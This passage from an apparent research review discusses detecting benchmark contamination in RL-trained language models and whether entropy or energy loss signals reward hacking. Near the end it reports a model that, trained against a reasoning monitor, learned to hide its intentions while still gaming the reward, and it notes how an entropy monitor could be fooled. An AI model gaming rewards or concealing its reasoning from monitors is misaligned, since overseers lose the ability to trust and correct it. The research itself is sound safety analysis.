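To test the method, Tao and colleagues put some benchmark questions into the reinforcement learning data and kept others out. For two AIME mathematics competitions, they used half the problems for training. For two sets of logic puzzles, they trained on the existing training questions and generated new puzzles for comparison.

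| Detector | Average AUROC, Qwen2.5-7B | Average AUROC, DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the response (perplexity) | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Recall, the best existing method | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Self-Critique was clearly better on average, but an AUROC of 0.64 or 0.70 is too low to show that a model has practised any particular question. The individual results are also uncertain because each AIME competition has only 30 problems. With 15 practised problems and 15 new ones, an AUROC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.09. The score compares entropies position by position, which adds more noise because one extra sentence near the beginning shifts the rest of the sequence and can make two nearly identical solutions look different.

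Outsiders can use the method if a provider's interface returns a few token probabilities. Calculating entropy from only the three most likely tokens instead of the top 50 lowered the AUROC by about 0.01 on two of the benchmarks. In this setting, entropy is useful for describing the path a solution takes, and its overall level matters little.

### Does entropy warn of reward hacking?

A model hacks its reward when it finds a way to score highly without doing what its developers want. A good warning sign would appear during training, before the model's real performance gets much worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to detect reward hacking. Energy loss is one of the signals that require the least compute. Miao and colleagues found that as reward hacking sets in, the activations in a model's final layer become much smaller than they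 were after supervised fine-tuning.

The size of the activations is their L1 norm, the sum of their absolute values. A layer with activations of 3, −4 and 1 has a norm of 8, and if training halves them all, the norm falls to 4. According to Wang and colleagues, this shrinkage limits how much information from the prompt can reach the response. A sharp drop therefore suggests that the model is ignoring the user's request and using a template that the reward model scores highly.

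Energy loss is distinct from entropy. Many language models rescale the final activations to a standard size before computing the logits, so halving those activations would leave the token probabilities, and therefore the entropy, unchanged. Energy loss has more in common with the mutual information measured in the *RAGEN-2* experiments, since both concern how much a response depends on its prompt. In those experiments, agents' reasoning lost its connection to the task while its entropy stayed high.

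There is little direct evidence that entropy is a warning sign of reward hacking. The survey's table of detection methods includes KL divergence, energy loss and several tests of reward models, but no entropy monitor. Experiments on other questions offer only indirect evidence, which is mixed. The model that earned its reward by repeating "Paris" had very low entropy. In Çağatan and Akgün's summarization experiments, the entropy bonus rose in the runs that over-optimized the reward and settled in the good ones. In Kwa and colleagues' theoretical example, a policy gains an enormous undeserved reward from one response in 100,000, which would barely affect its average entropy.

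Treating falling entropy as a warning sign would also produce many false alarms, because Cui and colleagues found that it usually accompanies the largest gains in accuracy in successful RLVR runs. A sudden change may still justify a closer look, but the cause may be a failure to explore, as with Verma's search agent, rather than reward hacking.

A proper test would compare many training runs, some with a sound reward and some with a reward known to be flawed. Researchers would record entropy before the models' true performance began to fall, then calculate how well it separated the two kinds of run. They would also need to compare entropy with simpler signals, such as response length and KL divergence from the reference model.

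Even a signal that passed this test could stop working if developers trained against it. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning to detect reward hacking. When developers added the monitor to the training objective, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept exploiting the reward. An entropy monitor would be easy to defeat in the same way. If developers penalized low entropy, a model could avoid the penalty by varying its wording while still hacking the reward in every response.
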